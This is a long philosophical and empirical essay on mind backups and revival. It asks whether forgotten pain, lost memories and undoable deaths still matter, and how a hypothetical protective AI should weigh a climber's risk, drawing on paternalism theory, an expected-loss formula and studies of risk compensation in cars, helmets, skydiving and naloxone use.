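Parfit also noticed that people don't feel the same relief when someone else's pain is over. He imagined living in exile and hearing that his mother would suffer terribly for months before dying, then learning the next day that she had already suffered and died. This would hardly comfort him. A protective AI is in a position like the son's, since the pain belongs to someone else, and it has no good reason to count pain for less once it is over.

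If forgotten pain did not count, someone could also torture a person every afternoon, kill them painlessly and restore them from that morning's backup without doing them much harm. Fitch raises a similar danger in Hanson's world, where ems can press an "undo" button to return to an earlier state after an embarrassing mistake. Someone else might learn to control the button and use it to torture them. Few people would deny that the victim had grounds for complaint, even though they remembered none of the sessions.

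Some real patients have felt pain and then forgotten it. In the early twentieth century, many women gave birth in "twilight sleep", a state induced by morphine and scopolamine that blocked the memory of pain more than the pain itself. Some of them screamed and thrashed so violently that staff tied them down, yet they remembered little or nothing afterwards. Nobody can now say how much pain they felt, because the drugs dulled their awareness as well as their memory.

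The dental patient's account gives some reason to think that awareness can continue when memories don't form. The sedation included midazolam, a drug that can block new memories, but during the forgotten hour the patient multiplied 27 by 69, needing only reminders of the numbers, and solved a word puzzle about as well as usual. The hour does not seem to have been painful, but someone thinking so clearly could very probably have felt pain. Another reader concluded from messages they had sent after their own sedation that coherent conversation doesn't require awareness. A third had a concussion as a teenager and asked the same questions every few minutes until the family put a note with the answers on the bedroom door. That reader knows only from the family how distressing it was.

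A backup may make dying less frightening for someone who takes Hanson's second attitude, but it doesn't make the injuries hurt less. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias makes the same point about being shot in the face while a copy exists elsewhere. The AI should therefore count the climber's two hours in full when it decides what to allow. The climber can still accept the risk of pain, as patients do before surgery, but should think of it as something that will happen to them.

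### Promises, crimes and other people's memories

Other people still remember the time that the restored person has lost. Shriya promised in July to give some lectures in China, but after being restored from an earlier backup, she doesn't remember the promise and dreads going. Schwitzgebel thinks she should perhaps keep it if her backup is five months old, maybe not if it is five years old, and presumably not if she has come back as a child.

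People today are still bound by promises they have forgotten, so forgetting is a weak excuse if the restored Shriya is the person who made this one. The age of the backup still matters, because a Shriya who is five years younger may not know enough to give the lectures, and a child can't be held to a contract. Schwitzgebel also assumes that the restored Shriya keeps the original's possessions. It would be unfair for her to keep the money she earned in July but not the debts, so if she can't do what she promised, she should at least pay for the trouble she causes.

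Crimes are a harder case. Suppose Shriya committed one in July and was then restored from her March backup. Schwitzgebel offers her a clever defence. If technicians had put the March backup into a second body straight away, that person would have lived her own life and would not be to blame for what the other Shriya did in July. The restored Shriya, he argues, differs from that person only because her backup was installed later.

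Someone who thinks the restored Shriya is the original has to say that the delay matters, because in the real case there was only one Shriya and she committed the crime. Forgetting a crime does not excuse it, just as forgetting a promise does not excuse breaking it. Courts do not generally acquit drivers just because they were too drunk to remember the crash. But the restored Shriya may have lost the motive as well as the memory. If she was already planning the crime in March, she still has the plan, but if she committed it out of a resentment that grew between March and July, she no longer has that resentment, and prison would do little to reform her or protect anyone from her.

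A reader of Schwitzgebel's essay gives a practical reason to punish the restored Shriya either way. If restoration wiped out guilt, people who didn't mind losing a few months could commit crimes and then restore an earlier copy. For example, a thief could make a backup, rob a bank, bury the money, leave a note saying where it is, and jump off a cliff. The person who woke up would be rich and remember nothing of the robbery. Confiscating the money would remove most of the temptation to rob, but not the temptation to murder out of hatred. The same rules should apply to credit and blame. If Shriya may accept a Nobel Prize for work she did in July, another of Schwitzgebel's examples, it is hard to see how she can disown what else she did that month.

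The losses to friends and family are less clear-cut. Suppose the climber and their partner quarrel on Monday evening and make up over breakfast on Tuesday, a few hours before the fall. On Wednesday the climber comes home still angry, and the partner has to make peace again with someone who doesn't know they already have. Anyone who befriended the climber on Tuesday morning is now a stranger to them.

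In his talk *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects people to be annoyed when they tell a copy something and its original doesn't remember it. For ems, he suggests copying a whole team, who then work together and end together, so that nobody outside the team has anything to remember. Two friends who died on the same climb would be in a similar position, since both would come back with memories that end at the previous midnight. But the AI could not restore a partner at home to the same point without also erasing the partner's day.

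Other people may also have to grieve, at least for a while. Alaleh waits a week for Shriya to come back, and afterwards she alone remembers their last five months together. Schwitzgebel thinks there is something to mourn, though less than after an ordinary death. The return may not help someone who saw the death very much. If the climber's child watched the fall, the child may have nightmares for years. The parent who comes home cheerful the next day will not remember the fall and may find it hard to understand why the child is still upset.

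### How far more frequent backups would help

If people die at random times, the average gap between the last backup and death is half the time between backups. Changing from yearly to nightly backups would therefore cut it from six months to twelve hours. This would prevent most of the problems with forgotten promises and crimes, and nearly all the lost progress in hobbies such as knitting.

Backing up just before a risky activity can reduce the loss even more. In *Your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat*, a holidaymaker has a local AI scan their brain just before they go lava rafting. If the climber did the same at the foot of the cliff, they would keep the reconciliation at breakfast and lose only the climb. To keep most of the climb too, they would need backups every few minutes on the way up.

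The table describes a hypothetical person who dies at a random time after two hours of severe pain. No backup schedule reduces the pain, and frequent backups make people more likely to remember it.

| Time between backups | Average gap | Pain felt | Pain remembered, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 6 months | 2 hours | Less than a second |
| One day | 12 hours | 2 hours | 5 minutes |
| One hour | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 1 hour 30 minutes |
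| One minute | 30 seconds | 2 hours | Almost 2 hours |

The five-minute average for daily backups is a little misleading, because eleven people in twelve would remember none of the pain and the twelfth would remember about an hour of it.

An AI with a backup from every minute could restore the climber from just before the fall. The climber would then remember nearly all of the climb but not the two hours on the ground. If the climber had been frightened for most of the way up, though, the AI could not remove the memory of the fear without also removing most of the climb. It should ask people beforehand which they would prefer, because they will be dead when it has to choose a backup.

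Some people might want to go back much further. Schwitzgebel imagines that the restored Shriya falls into a severe depression and ends her life, hoping that a third Shriya, restored from before the depression, will be happier. He asks whether this is suicide. If the third Shriya is the same person, it is closer to a drastic treatment that erases several months of her memories. It might not work, since whatever made her depressed could do so again, and she would not remember what she had already tried.

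## Does a danger that can be undone still count as a risk?

Whether a climb is still risky for someone with a mind backup depends on what "risk" means. If one climb in a thousand ends in a fatal fall, the odds are the same for a climber whose mind the AI recorded at midnight, and the fall still hurts. The backup changes only how much the climber could permanently lose.

"Risk" can mean a chance of any harm, including a broken leg that heals by spring, and revival does not reduce that chance. More often people mean a chance of lasting harm, which is why they call climbing without a rope risky but not an injection, although the injection will certainly hurt. If restoration works and the restored person is the same person as the climber, revival removes nearly all of this risk. "Risk" can also mean exposure to danger, whatever the outcome. Someone who walks across a minefield unhurt has still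 run a risk, and some legal theorists think that whoever sent them across has harmed them. The argument for revival is therefore strongest against people who object to the climb because it could cause lasting harm.

### Why permanence matters to paternalists

Many arguments for paternalism depend on a choice being permanent. The best-known example is Mill's refusal to let people sell themselves into slavery, but he also worried about permanent choices in his writing on economics. Gerald Dworkin discusses both passages in his essay "Paternalism" (1972). Mill thought that people usually judge their own interests best. He trusted their judgement less when they tried to settle irrevocably what would be good for them in the distant future, because they would be choosing before they had the relevant experience and could not change course once they had it.

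Revival only partly addresses this worry. The restored climber is free to stop climbing without a rope, but has lost the experience that might have been a reason to stop. Repairing the original brain may help more, because the climber might then remember enough of the day to regret the climb.

Dworkin argues that because people know they are sometimes ignorant, tempted or upset, it would be rational for them to let others stop them in certain situations, as a kind of insurance against decisions that are "far-reaching, potentially dangerous and irreversible". He thinks each of these features matters. Learning chess is hard to reverse, since a keen player won't easily give it up, but it does not endanger a whole way of life. He thinks rational people would accept an enforced waiting period before suicide, because death is permanent and the fear or depression behind the decision may pass. People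 who expected to be revived the next morning would want less of this insurance, and so would have less reason to authorise an AI to stop them from climbing a cliff.

Dworkin never thought permanence was enough to justify a ban, though. He says people are entitled to take some very great risks with their lives, such as mountain climbing. A ban on climbing would take away something that may be central to a climber's idea of who they are, whereas having to wear a seat belt hardly affects a drive. He would probably let someone climb without a mind backup.

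Revival matters more for the principle at the end of his essay, that a society must achieve its aim without restricting liberty if it can, even at great expense. Under this principle, an AI that could save climbers by restoring them from backups would have no right to close the cliff just because backups were expensive. But this holds only if restoration does save them. If the person who wakes up is someone new, the climber has not been saved, and the AI has no alternative to closing the cliff that achieves the same aim.

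The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought competent adults have the right to make choices they understand, even permanent ones such as becoming a slave. In *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy* (1983), he imagines someone who agrees to become a slave in return for a very large donation to medical research, and asks whether this is any stranger than risking one's life to race motorcycles or climb mountains. Courts could still refuse to enforce the contract for reasons other than its permanence, such as the manhunts they would need to recover runaways.

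For Feinberg, permanence affects how carefully other people should check that a choice is voluntary. As Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg argues in *Harm to Self* that a choice has to be "voluntary enough", and that the standard rises with the size and irreversibility of the possible harm. If someone is about to spread cherry jam on toast thinking it is strawberry, an onlooker could kindly warn them but shouldn't use force. If someone is pouring arsenic on their eggs, an onlooker should stop them and find out whether they know what it is. Feinberg treats permanent harms more strictly because an onlooker who misjudges such a choice can never correct the mistake.

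A protective AI with a working backup could often undo its mistakes. If it mistook a drunk climber for a sober one and the climber died, it could restore the climber the next day. It could therefore accept a lower standard of voluntariness than it would without a backup, perhaps a short conversation at the foot of the cliff instead of a week's reflection.

The standard would still be higher than it is for jam. Feinberg's test also depends on how serious and how likely the harm is, and a fall can be agonising. He thought the possibility of death should always keep the standard fairly high, because all deaths are equally irrevocable. That reason still has some force if the archive might fail or the restored person might not be the climber. Climbers used to need to know only about the rock, the weather and their own ability. A climber relying on a backup should also know what it preserves and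 how little philosophers agree about whether anyone survives restoration.

### Undoing a harm and making up for it

If a thief returns a stolen car in perfect condition after a week, the owner has still gone a week without it. The thief can pay for the owner's taxis, but that only compensates for the lost week. Similarly, if the restored person is the climber, the AI has given back the decades that the fall would have taken, but it can at most compensate for the lost afternoon and the pain.

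Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defines compensation as full if it leaves a person no worse off overall than they would have been without the harm. The AI might well meet this standard. For example, it could slow the climber's ageing enough to add a few days of life, and many people would accept that in return for fifteen lost hours.

Restoration would even help with the case Nozick found hardest, which is compensating someone who has been killed. Money for relatives or an elaborate grave does little for the person who died. Nozick suggested that people could sell, while still alive, the right to whatever a killer would owe their estate. Restoration would bring back someone to receive the compensation, but if that person is not the climber who died, the AI would have compensated the wrong person.

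Even if the AI always compensated the right person in full, people would still be afraid, on Nozick's view. Someone who hears that a neighbour slipped, broke an arm and won $2,000 may think the neighbour was lucky. But if a stranger told the same person, "I may break your arm in the next month," and promised to pay $2,000 if he did, that person would probably spend the month jumping at noises. Offering $500 more than full compensation would not remove the fear, and neither would using a machine that could be trusted to break the arm and do nothing worse. Yet few people would spend a month in dread because someone might take their car and fully compensate them for it.

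Nozick concluded that fear is "not a global emotion". It attaches to the painful part of a package, even when a person thinks the whole package is worth having. This explains how a climber could trust the backup completely and still be terrified when a handhold breaks. The climber may only be afraid of hitting the ground, so the AI should not take the terror as evidence that the climber doubts restoration.

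Nozick used this to explain why a society should ban assault even if every attacker fully compensates the victim. Allowing it would frighten everyone, including the many people who are never attacked and so never compensated. The same reasoning applies to someone who pushes strangers off cliffs and leaves the AI to restore them, but not to the climber. Nozick says in a footnote that it would be unreasonable to restrict other people because someone fears what he himself might agree to, and he thinks people may do anything to themselves unless they owe it to someone else not to. The climber's partner may be frightened too, but for Nozick that does not justify a ban either, because the climb does not violate the partner's rights.

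Nozick was less sure how deep these fears go. People who grew up with frequent, random attacks might learn to tolerate them, and then fear would be a rather shallow explanation of why societies prohibit assault. People who grew up with backups might likewise stop fearing death while still fearing pain. In another footnote, Nozick wonders whether someone who endangers others could compensate them with tranquillisers instead of money. A protective AI could probably keep a whole population calm, so it should not assume that an arrangement is acceptable just because nobody is afraid of it.

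Nozick's wider aim was to show that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that this attempt fails at every step. The observation about broken arms doesn't depend on the success of that attempt and seems right.

### Is exposure to danger a harm in itself?

Fear can't be the whole problem with endangering people, because some of them never learn they were in danger. Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* describes Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who does not notice her. On several plausible accounts Beth wrongs Adam, but it is much less obvious that she harms him, since he walks home exactly as he would have if she had taken a taxi.

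The difference matters to lawyers because tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, usually awards damages only to people who have suffered harm. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2023) cites a long line of scholars who treat this as a general feature of tort. If exposure to risk is itself a harm, Adam might have a claim against a driver who never touched him. *Is Risk a Harm?* (Finkelstein, 2003) is the best-known defence of that idea. According to an essay in the student law journal *LEX LOCI 2013*, Finkelstein argues that exposure to risk should count as a harm equivalent to physical injury.

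Critics reply that Adam has lost nothing. Scheuerman (2024), in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, considers people who sue over a defective product before it injures them, and argues that risk alone does not set back anyone's interests. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, criticises regulators for relying on "frequentist" risk, which is roughly how often harm occurs in a group of similar cases. Adler thinks this kind of risk has no moral significance of its own and should not make anyone liable, at least if liability requires harm.

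The legal philosopher Stephen Perry raises another objection, that the world may be deterministic. If so, someone who knew every fact about Beth's car and Adam's route could have said in advance that she would miss him. The apparent chance of injury would then reflect only ignorance about the outcome. *LEX LOCI 2013* reports Finkelstein's answer that this matters only if injuries and other bad outcomes are the only harms that deserve compensation, which is the point in dispute. That reply is fair, but it does not explain what Adam lost.

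Perry's objection would matter in practice for a protective AI, which might know far more than any driver or climber. If it could tell from the wind, the rock and the climber's tired fingers which climb in a thousand would end in a fall, it could allow the other 999. Preventing that one climb would still be paternalistic if the climber wanted to go anyway, but the AI would interfere far less often. The climber would still be taking a risk every time, because they could not make the same prediction.

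Some philosophers hold people liable for imposing a risk, even if no harm results. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta defend David McCarthy's suggestion that the practice of compensation reflects a basic norm of this kind. Nozick had considered a similar idea. A society can ban a risky act, allow it if the person responsible compensates anyone who gets hurt, or allow it if they compensate everyone they endanger. He thought the third option would be fairer than letting people impose ordinary risks on each other for free, but that working out all the payments would be enormously cumbersome. An AI could probably calculate these payments easily.

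In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel gives a version of the problem that fits revival better. The villain Dr. Evil deletes Shriya's backup, which she never needs, and she never learns that it is gone. Schwitzgebel is sure that Dr. Evil has wronged her by putting her at risk, but asks how badly, and whether the wrong is more like assault or reckless endangerment.

Deleting Shriya's backup sharply raises her chance of lasting harm from parachuting, though an accident is no more likely than before. Dr. Evil's act is therefore closer to reckless endangerment than to assault, although it is deliberate. In many legal systems, assault includes making someone expect an attack, and Shriya does not expect one.

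We can explain most of what is wrong here without deciding whether exposure is a harm. Shriya paid for the backup, so Dr. Evil has destroyed something valuable that belonged to her. Similarly, a homeowner whose fire insurance is secretly cancelled has lost their cover even if the house never burns down. Dr. Evil has also spoiled Shriya's later choices. If she jumps because she believes she has a backup, she is accepting a small risk of permanent death but running a much larger one. By Feinberg's standard, her jump is less voluntary than it looks. A protective AI that discovers a gap in its archive should therefore tell the people affected before they next do anything dangerous, even if it expects to replace the missing copies within the hour.

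Schwitzgebel also asks whether the answer depends on who the restored Shriya would be, and it does. If she would only be a similar successor, a fatal accident would have permanently killed the original Shriya even with the backup, so deleting it has not made her permanent death any more likely. Dr. Evil has still taken away the successor who would have carried on her life and looked after Alaleh. That is a serious wrong, but it is closer to destroying her life's work than to endangering her life.

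Even if being in danger is a harm, the climber accepted it by choosing to be on the cliff, so the dispute over exposure gives the AI little reason to intervene in this case.

### How much is left to lose?

The loss that the AI should still worry about is the residual risk, which is the expected loss that remains from a danger when revival is available. For a single climb, it is

L = p[(1 − cq)V + cq(g + s)]

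Here p is the chance of a fatal accident, q is the chance that restoration works, which depends on the quality of the backup and the safety of the archive, and c is the climber's credence in survival. V is the life the climber has left, g is the gap and s is the suffering, all measured in time. The product cq is the chance that a climber who dies comes back and really is the climber. The loss is then only the gap and the suffering, rather than all of the remaining life.

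Suppose the chance of a fatal fall (p) is 1 in 1,000, the chance that revival works (q) is 99.9%, the climber has 50 years left, the gap is fifteen hours and death is painless. Without a backup, the expected loss per climb is one thousandth of 50 years, or about 18 days. With a backup and complete confidence in survival, a climber who has a fatal fall has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 50 years and otherwise loses fifteen hours, which averages about 19 days. Only one climb in a thousand ends in a fatal fall, so the expected loss per climb is about 27 minutes.

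| Credence in survival | Expected loss per climb |
|---|---|
| No backup | about 18 days |
| 50% | about 9 days |
| 90% | about 44 hours |
| 99% | about 5 hours |
| 100% | about 27 minutes |

A climber who is certain of surviving through revival could make about 970 climbs with a backup for the same expected loss as one climb without it. A climber who puts the chance of surviving that way at 50% could make only two.

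At a credence of 100%, about 26 of the 27 minutes come from the small chance that restoration fails, and less than one comes from the gap. The AI could therefore reduce the loss far more by making its archive more reliable than by making backups more often. At a credence of 50%, even perfect reliability would save only about 13 minutes out of nine days. Almost all the remaining loss would come from doubt about personal identity, which better engineering would not reduce.

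These figures matter even to hard paternalists. Arneson argues that the right to choose for oneself can't be absolute, because interference sometimes restricts a person very little and protects something of enormous value to them. Closing a cliff restricts the climber just as much whether or not there is a backup. If closing the cliff protects 27 minutes instead of 18 days, the AI has very little reason to do so under Arneson's argument. If it protects nine days, the reason is half as strong as without a backup, and some hard paternalists would still close the cliff.

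### Where the formula goes wrong

Pain is hard to convert into time. Suppose every fatal fall involves two hours of agony, and the climber would give up 30 days of ordinary life to avoid it. For a climber who is certain of surviving, this adds about 43 minutes to the expected loss, more than all the other losses combined. Someone else might give up only a day, so the AI has no obviously correct exchange rate to use.

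The formula also counts suffering only when the climber survives. But people who die permanently suffer too, and a backup does not cause the pain of a fall. A better version is

L = p[(1 − cq)V + cqg + s]

The change doesn't affect the worked example, where s is zero, and has very little effect whenever the pain is small compared with 50 years of life. Without the change, though, a backup could look harmful to someone with only a few days left to live and severe pain ahead.

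The remaining life might be much longer than 50 years, because an AI that could restore people could perhaps also cure ageing. If the climber had a thousand years left, the expected loss with complete confidence in survival would rise from 27 minutes to nearly nine hours. Better medicine would increase the expected loss from the same climb because a failed restoration would take away more years of life.

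Averaging also obscures a difference between the two kinds of doubt. Suppose a million people each make the climb once. About 1,000 of them fall to their deaths, and the AI fails to restore about one. Such failures are independent of one another, so the AI can predict roughly how many there will be. The doubt about survival is different if a single theory is true of everyone, because restoration then saved either nearly all of the 1,000 or none of them. At a credence of 50%, the formula instead counts about half of them as permanently dead. An AI responsible for the whole population might reasonably be more cautious about this than a climber deciding for themselves. But if conventionalists are right that survival depends partly on each person's attitudes, some of the restored people could have survived and others not.

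The formula fits worst with views on which survival comes in degrees, such as Schwitzgebel's. If Shriya died at thirty-five and came back as she was at five, and we were completely confident that she had survived, the formula would count a loss of thirty years, however little of the adult Shriya came back. Someone who holds his view could replace c with a fraction for how much of the person survives, close to one for the climber's fifteen hours and close to zero for Shriya's thirty years. They would then have to avoid counting the gap twice, since the fraction already includes some of the loss it caused. The fraction would also give the same result for someone who was certain to half survive as for someone with an even chance of surviving completely, although a climber might reasonably accept one and refuse the other.

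## Would people take more risks if death could be undone?

For a climber who is certain of surviving through restoration, a backup cuts the expected loss of life per climb from 18 days to 27 minutes. That figure assumes the climber keeps climbing as often and as carefully as before, which many economists and psychologists would doubt. Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safeguard has made the consequences less likely or less bad. If people with backups took enough extra risk, they could lose as much life as they did without backups.

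### Why a backup should make people less careful

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, from self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller if it happens. Checking a cliff for loose rock is self-protection. A backup is self-insurance, because it reduces what a climber loses in a fall without preventing the fall. Climbers with backups would have less reason to avoid falling, so they should be less careful.

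Suppose a climber can halve the chance of a fatal fall, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, by spending an hour inspecting the route. Without a backup, that hour saves an expected nine days of life. For a climber who has a backup and is 50% confident of surviving through it, the hour still saves about four and a half days. For a climber who is certain of surviving, it saves only about 14 minutes, so one who cared only about lost time would skip the inspection.

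Insurance usually makes people less careful when the insurer can't see what precautions they take, according to Healthcare Economist, a blog that summarises Ehrlich and Becker's paper. If the insurer can see those precautions and charges careful customers less, people still have a reason to take care. A free backup wouldn't give a climber that reason, because there is no premium to lower by being careful.

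The economist Sam Peltzman applied similar reasoning to cars in 1975. He recalls in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong) arguing that seat belts encourage reckless driving because they make drivers less likely to be harmed in a crash. According to *Risk Homeostasis* (Napier, Findley and Self, 2020), he thought safety competes with other things people want, such as speed, comfort and excitement. On this view, drivers could trade some, all or none of their extra safety for speed, and only evidence can show how much.

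The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, known as risk homeostasis. As the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) explains it, people have a target level of risk, which they accept in return for the benefits of what they are doing. If something makes them safer than their target, they take more risks until they return to it, and the death rate stays about the same.

This theory doesn't make a clear prediction for the climber. If climbers aim for a fixed chance of a fatal fall, a backup should change nothing, because it doesn't affect that chance. If they aim for a fixed expected loss of life, a backup should lead them to take far more risks. Without backups, nobody needs to know which target people have, because anyone who dies in a fall loses the rest of their life.

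### Cars and racing drivers

Peltzman's research assistant estimated how many people would have died on American roads without the new safety rules, and could find no benefit from them. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, explains that Peltzman thought more deaths outside the cars had cancelled the gains for people inside them. If he was right, drivers had shifted some of the danger to pedestrians and others who got nothing in return.

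Later researchers mostly found a smaller effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that drivers compensated somewhat, but engineering improvements appeared to save far more people than the change in driving killed. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no compensation. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most tests had found some compensation but had used aggregate data, such as national figures. Such data make it hard to tell whether drivers changed their behaviour or something else changed at the same time. Ordinary drivers probably offset some of the safety benefit, but not all of it.

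*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examines Formula One from 1963 to 1973 and estimates that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, so that on average the safety changes left the number of driver casualties the same. The drivers responded more strongly to changes in the chance that an accident would kill them than to changes in safety generally. A backup is much like lowering that chance, since it leaves accidents as likely as before but makes them less final.

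Racing drivers gain a lot from going slightly faster, and when some use safer cars to speed up, their rivals are under pressure to do the same. People who climb alone without ropes have no such rivals, but they value something that only a dangerous activity offers, so they may respond to added safety more like racing drivers than like commuters.

### Does feeling safe make people reckless about everything?

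If having a backup made people bolder in general, they might also take more risks that it doesn't protect against, such as gambling their savings. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, tested a similar possibility. They told 80 people they were in an eye-tracking study and gave each a fake eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The participants then played a computer game in which each button press inflated a balloon and earned them more pretend money. The balloon could burst at any point, and players who had not stopped by then lost that round's money.

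On rounds where the balloon did not burst, people in helmets pumped it 40 times on average, and people in caps 31 times. The helmet could not protect anyone from losing pretend money, and the participants did not know the experiment was about safety equipment. Gamble and Walker suggested the helmet had unconsciously activated ideas about safety, but said researchers would need to repeat the result in real settings.

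Attempts to find similar effects have been discouraging. In *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*, Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019) gave helmets to half of 40 participants and did not find that wearers generally made riskier choices, but they used a different game, so this was not an exact replication. Other experiments had suggested that people take more risks when reminded of God, perhaps because they expect divine protection. Two direct replications in *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?*, with 1,104 participants in total, did not find this effect. People living under a protective AI would not necessarily become reckless just from thinking about it.

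Evidence from real cycling also gives the theory little support. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen did not support the idea that helmets lead to riskier behaviour, three had mixed results, and two supported it. Both supportive studies, including the balloon experiment, came from the same laboratory. In ten studies, people who wore helmets behaved more safely than people who did not.

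Those ten studies are weak evidence that helmets don't make people reckless, because cautious people may be more likely to buy helmets. Observing the same people with and without a helmet is more useful. Only three studies in the review did this while people were cycling, and none supported risk compensation. In one, people who usually wore a helmet rode more slowly without it, but people who weren't used to helmets rode no faster with one. Someone who had grown up with backups might likewise be unusually cautious on a day when theirs wasn't working, even if getting their first backup hadn't made them bolder.

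A French trial did find some compensation, but only among men. *Risk Compensation* reports on 2,621 video recordings of 587 cyclists. Men averaged 19.2 km/h with helmets and 16.8 km/h without, while the difference for women was less than 0.5 km/h. The paper concludes that the men's extra speed was unlikely to cancel the protection from their helmets.

### Parachutes that open themselves

Skydiving is closer to the climber's situation, because it attracts people who enjoy danger and because mistakes are often fatal. In 1991 a German company introduced the Cypres, a device that opens the reserve parachute if a skydiver is still falling too fast at a set height. Napier and colleagues compared its spread in the United States with the causes of skydiving deaths.

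| Years | Deaths from opening no parachute, or opening it too late | Deaths while landing under an open parachute | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1994 | 40 | 20 | 128 |
| 1995–1998 | 14 | 52 | 143 |

The device seems to have worked, since by 1998 nobody was dying from failing to open a parachute in time. But landing deaths rose by slightly more than those deaths fell. Many skydivers were making fast turns close to the ground, and Napier and colleagues argue that the device had made them feel safe enough to take risks elsewhere in the jump.

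They also say that their figures can't prove this. The data cover only eight years, and the correlation between lives saved by the device and landing deaths is a modest 0.45. Anything else that made landings more dangerous in the 1990s, such as faster parachutes, would have produced the same pattern. They also had no figures for the number of jumps, so they could not calculate the risk per jump.

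Longer records suggest that the benefit was not permanently cancelled. *How Safe is Skydiving?*, from the United States Parachute Association (USPA), lists 117 deaths in about 12.8 million jumps from 2004 to 2008, and 65 deaths in about 18.5 million jumps from 2021 to 2025. The number of jumps rose by about 44%, while the death rate per jump fell by about 60%, although at least 90% of experienced skydivers now use an automatic device. Landing remains a common cause of death, and accounted for about a third of deaths between 2002 and 2021, according to USPA's *A Positive Direction*.

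The number of jumps matters as well as the danger of each one. Some of the additional jumps may have come from people who would not have jumped when it was more dangerous. Backups could likewise attract people to climbing cliffs without a rope who would otherwise never have considered it.

### Reviving people from an overdose

Naloxone is the closest thing to revival that researchers have studied for its effect on risk-taking. It reverses an opioid overdose within minutes, so someone who has stopped breathing can soon be awake and talking. In this report's terms, it is a form of repair. From about 2010, many American states passed laws that made naloxone easier to get and to give to others.

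Doleac and Mukherjee (2018), in *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*, used the different dates on which states passed these laws to compare outcomes before and after. They found that wider access led to more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts, with no measurable fall in deaths. Doleac told CNN (2018) that each use of opioids had become less likely to kill, but that people were using them often enough to offset this. If she was right, risk compensation had cancelled the whole benefit.

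Alexeev (2026), in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, argues that the study used wrong dates for some of the laws, that nobody can verify the source of its internet search data, and that its statistical tests were invalid. After correcting these problems, he found that the laws did not increase emergency admissions. Filter's *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper* adds that fifteen states had no hospital data for some periods. Filter is a magazine that supports harm reduction, so it is not neutral, but the errors Alexeev describes are serious.

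Other researchers have found that the laws saved lives. Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2019), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, linked them to 9–11% fewer opioid deaths between 1999 and 2014, with no increase in recreational use of prescription painkillers. Peet, Powell and Pacula (2024), in *Using Policy and Innovation to Improve Life-Saving Access to Naloxone*, found no fall in deaths from the early laws alone, but a significant fall after the nasal spray Narcan arrived in 2016. The 2024 study excluded deaths from synthetic opioids such as fentanyl.

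Peet and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to the introduction of naloxone spray. Before the spray, a bystander had to draw naloxone into a syringe and inject it, and laws letting pharmacists supply it added only 1.4 pharmacy claims per 100,000 residents. After the spray arrived, claims in the same states rose by a further 9.2 per 100,000. If few people had naloxone in the early years, the lack of a clear fall in deaths then is poor evidence that it was making users reckless.

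Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues (2023), in *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training*, compared interviews with 189 people who injected drugs in and around Melbourne before and after they learned to use naloxone and received a supply. They injected an average of 10 times a week before the training and 13 times a week afterwards. But once the researchers allowed for changes in factors such as housing, income and drug treatment, injecting was 9% lower after the training. The uncertainty ranged from 31% lower to 20% higher, so the study rules out a large increase but not a small one.

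Revival with naloxone can be very unpleasant because it causes sudden withdrawal. Lai, Goldfine and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten opioid users at a Massachusetts hospital for *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd*, and eight of them had been revived this way. All eight wanted to avoid going through it again, and one called it the worst pain he had ever felt. None of the ten reported using more opioids because naloxone was available, and some reported using less so that nobody would need to revive them. Lai and colleagues think the evidence contradicts news reports of "Lazarus parties", where people overdose on purpose and expect friends to revive them. Ten interviews at one hospital are too few to be conclusive, and some participants may have wanted to seem responsible, but their answers suggest that an unpleasant revival can make people more careful.

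Colledge-Frisby and colleagues mention the same worry about PrEP, the pills that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. The concern is that users will take more sexual risks and lose the benefit. PrEP does not prevent other sexually transmitted infections, so users who stopped using condoms could catch more of those even if PrEP greatly reduced HIV. Backups could shift harm in a similar way, from permanent death to pain and injury.

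### What changes when death is no longer permanent

Death is still permanent with all of these safeguards. A driver can still die in a safer car, and naloxone only helps if someone else is there to give it. The drug users in Massachusetts compared using alone to a death sentence. People who compensated only slightly for a moderate fall in danger might compensate much more if they thought they would lose fifteen hours by dying. Nobody has tested a safeguard that removes so much of the loss, so the evidence from cars and helmets is a poor guide to how much people would compensate.

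Pain and injury also deter people from taking risks, and a backup prevents neither. If most climbers hold back because they fear hitting the ground, rather than because they have weighed up the years of life they could lose, backups might change their behaviour little.

However, restoration would remove one of the ways people learn to be careful. Someone revived with naloxone remembers the withdrawal, but a climber restored from midnight backups could die twenty times and have no memory of falling. They would remember only waking up unhurt, which might teach them that dying is harmless.

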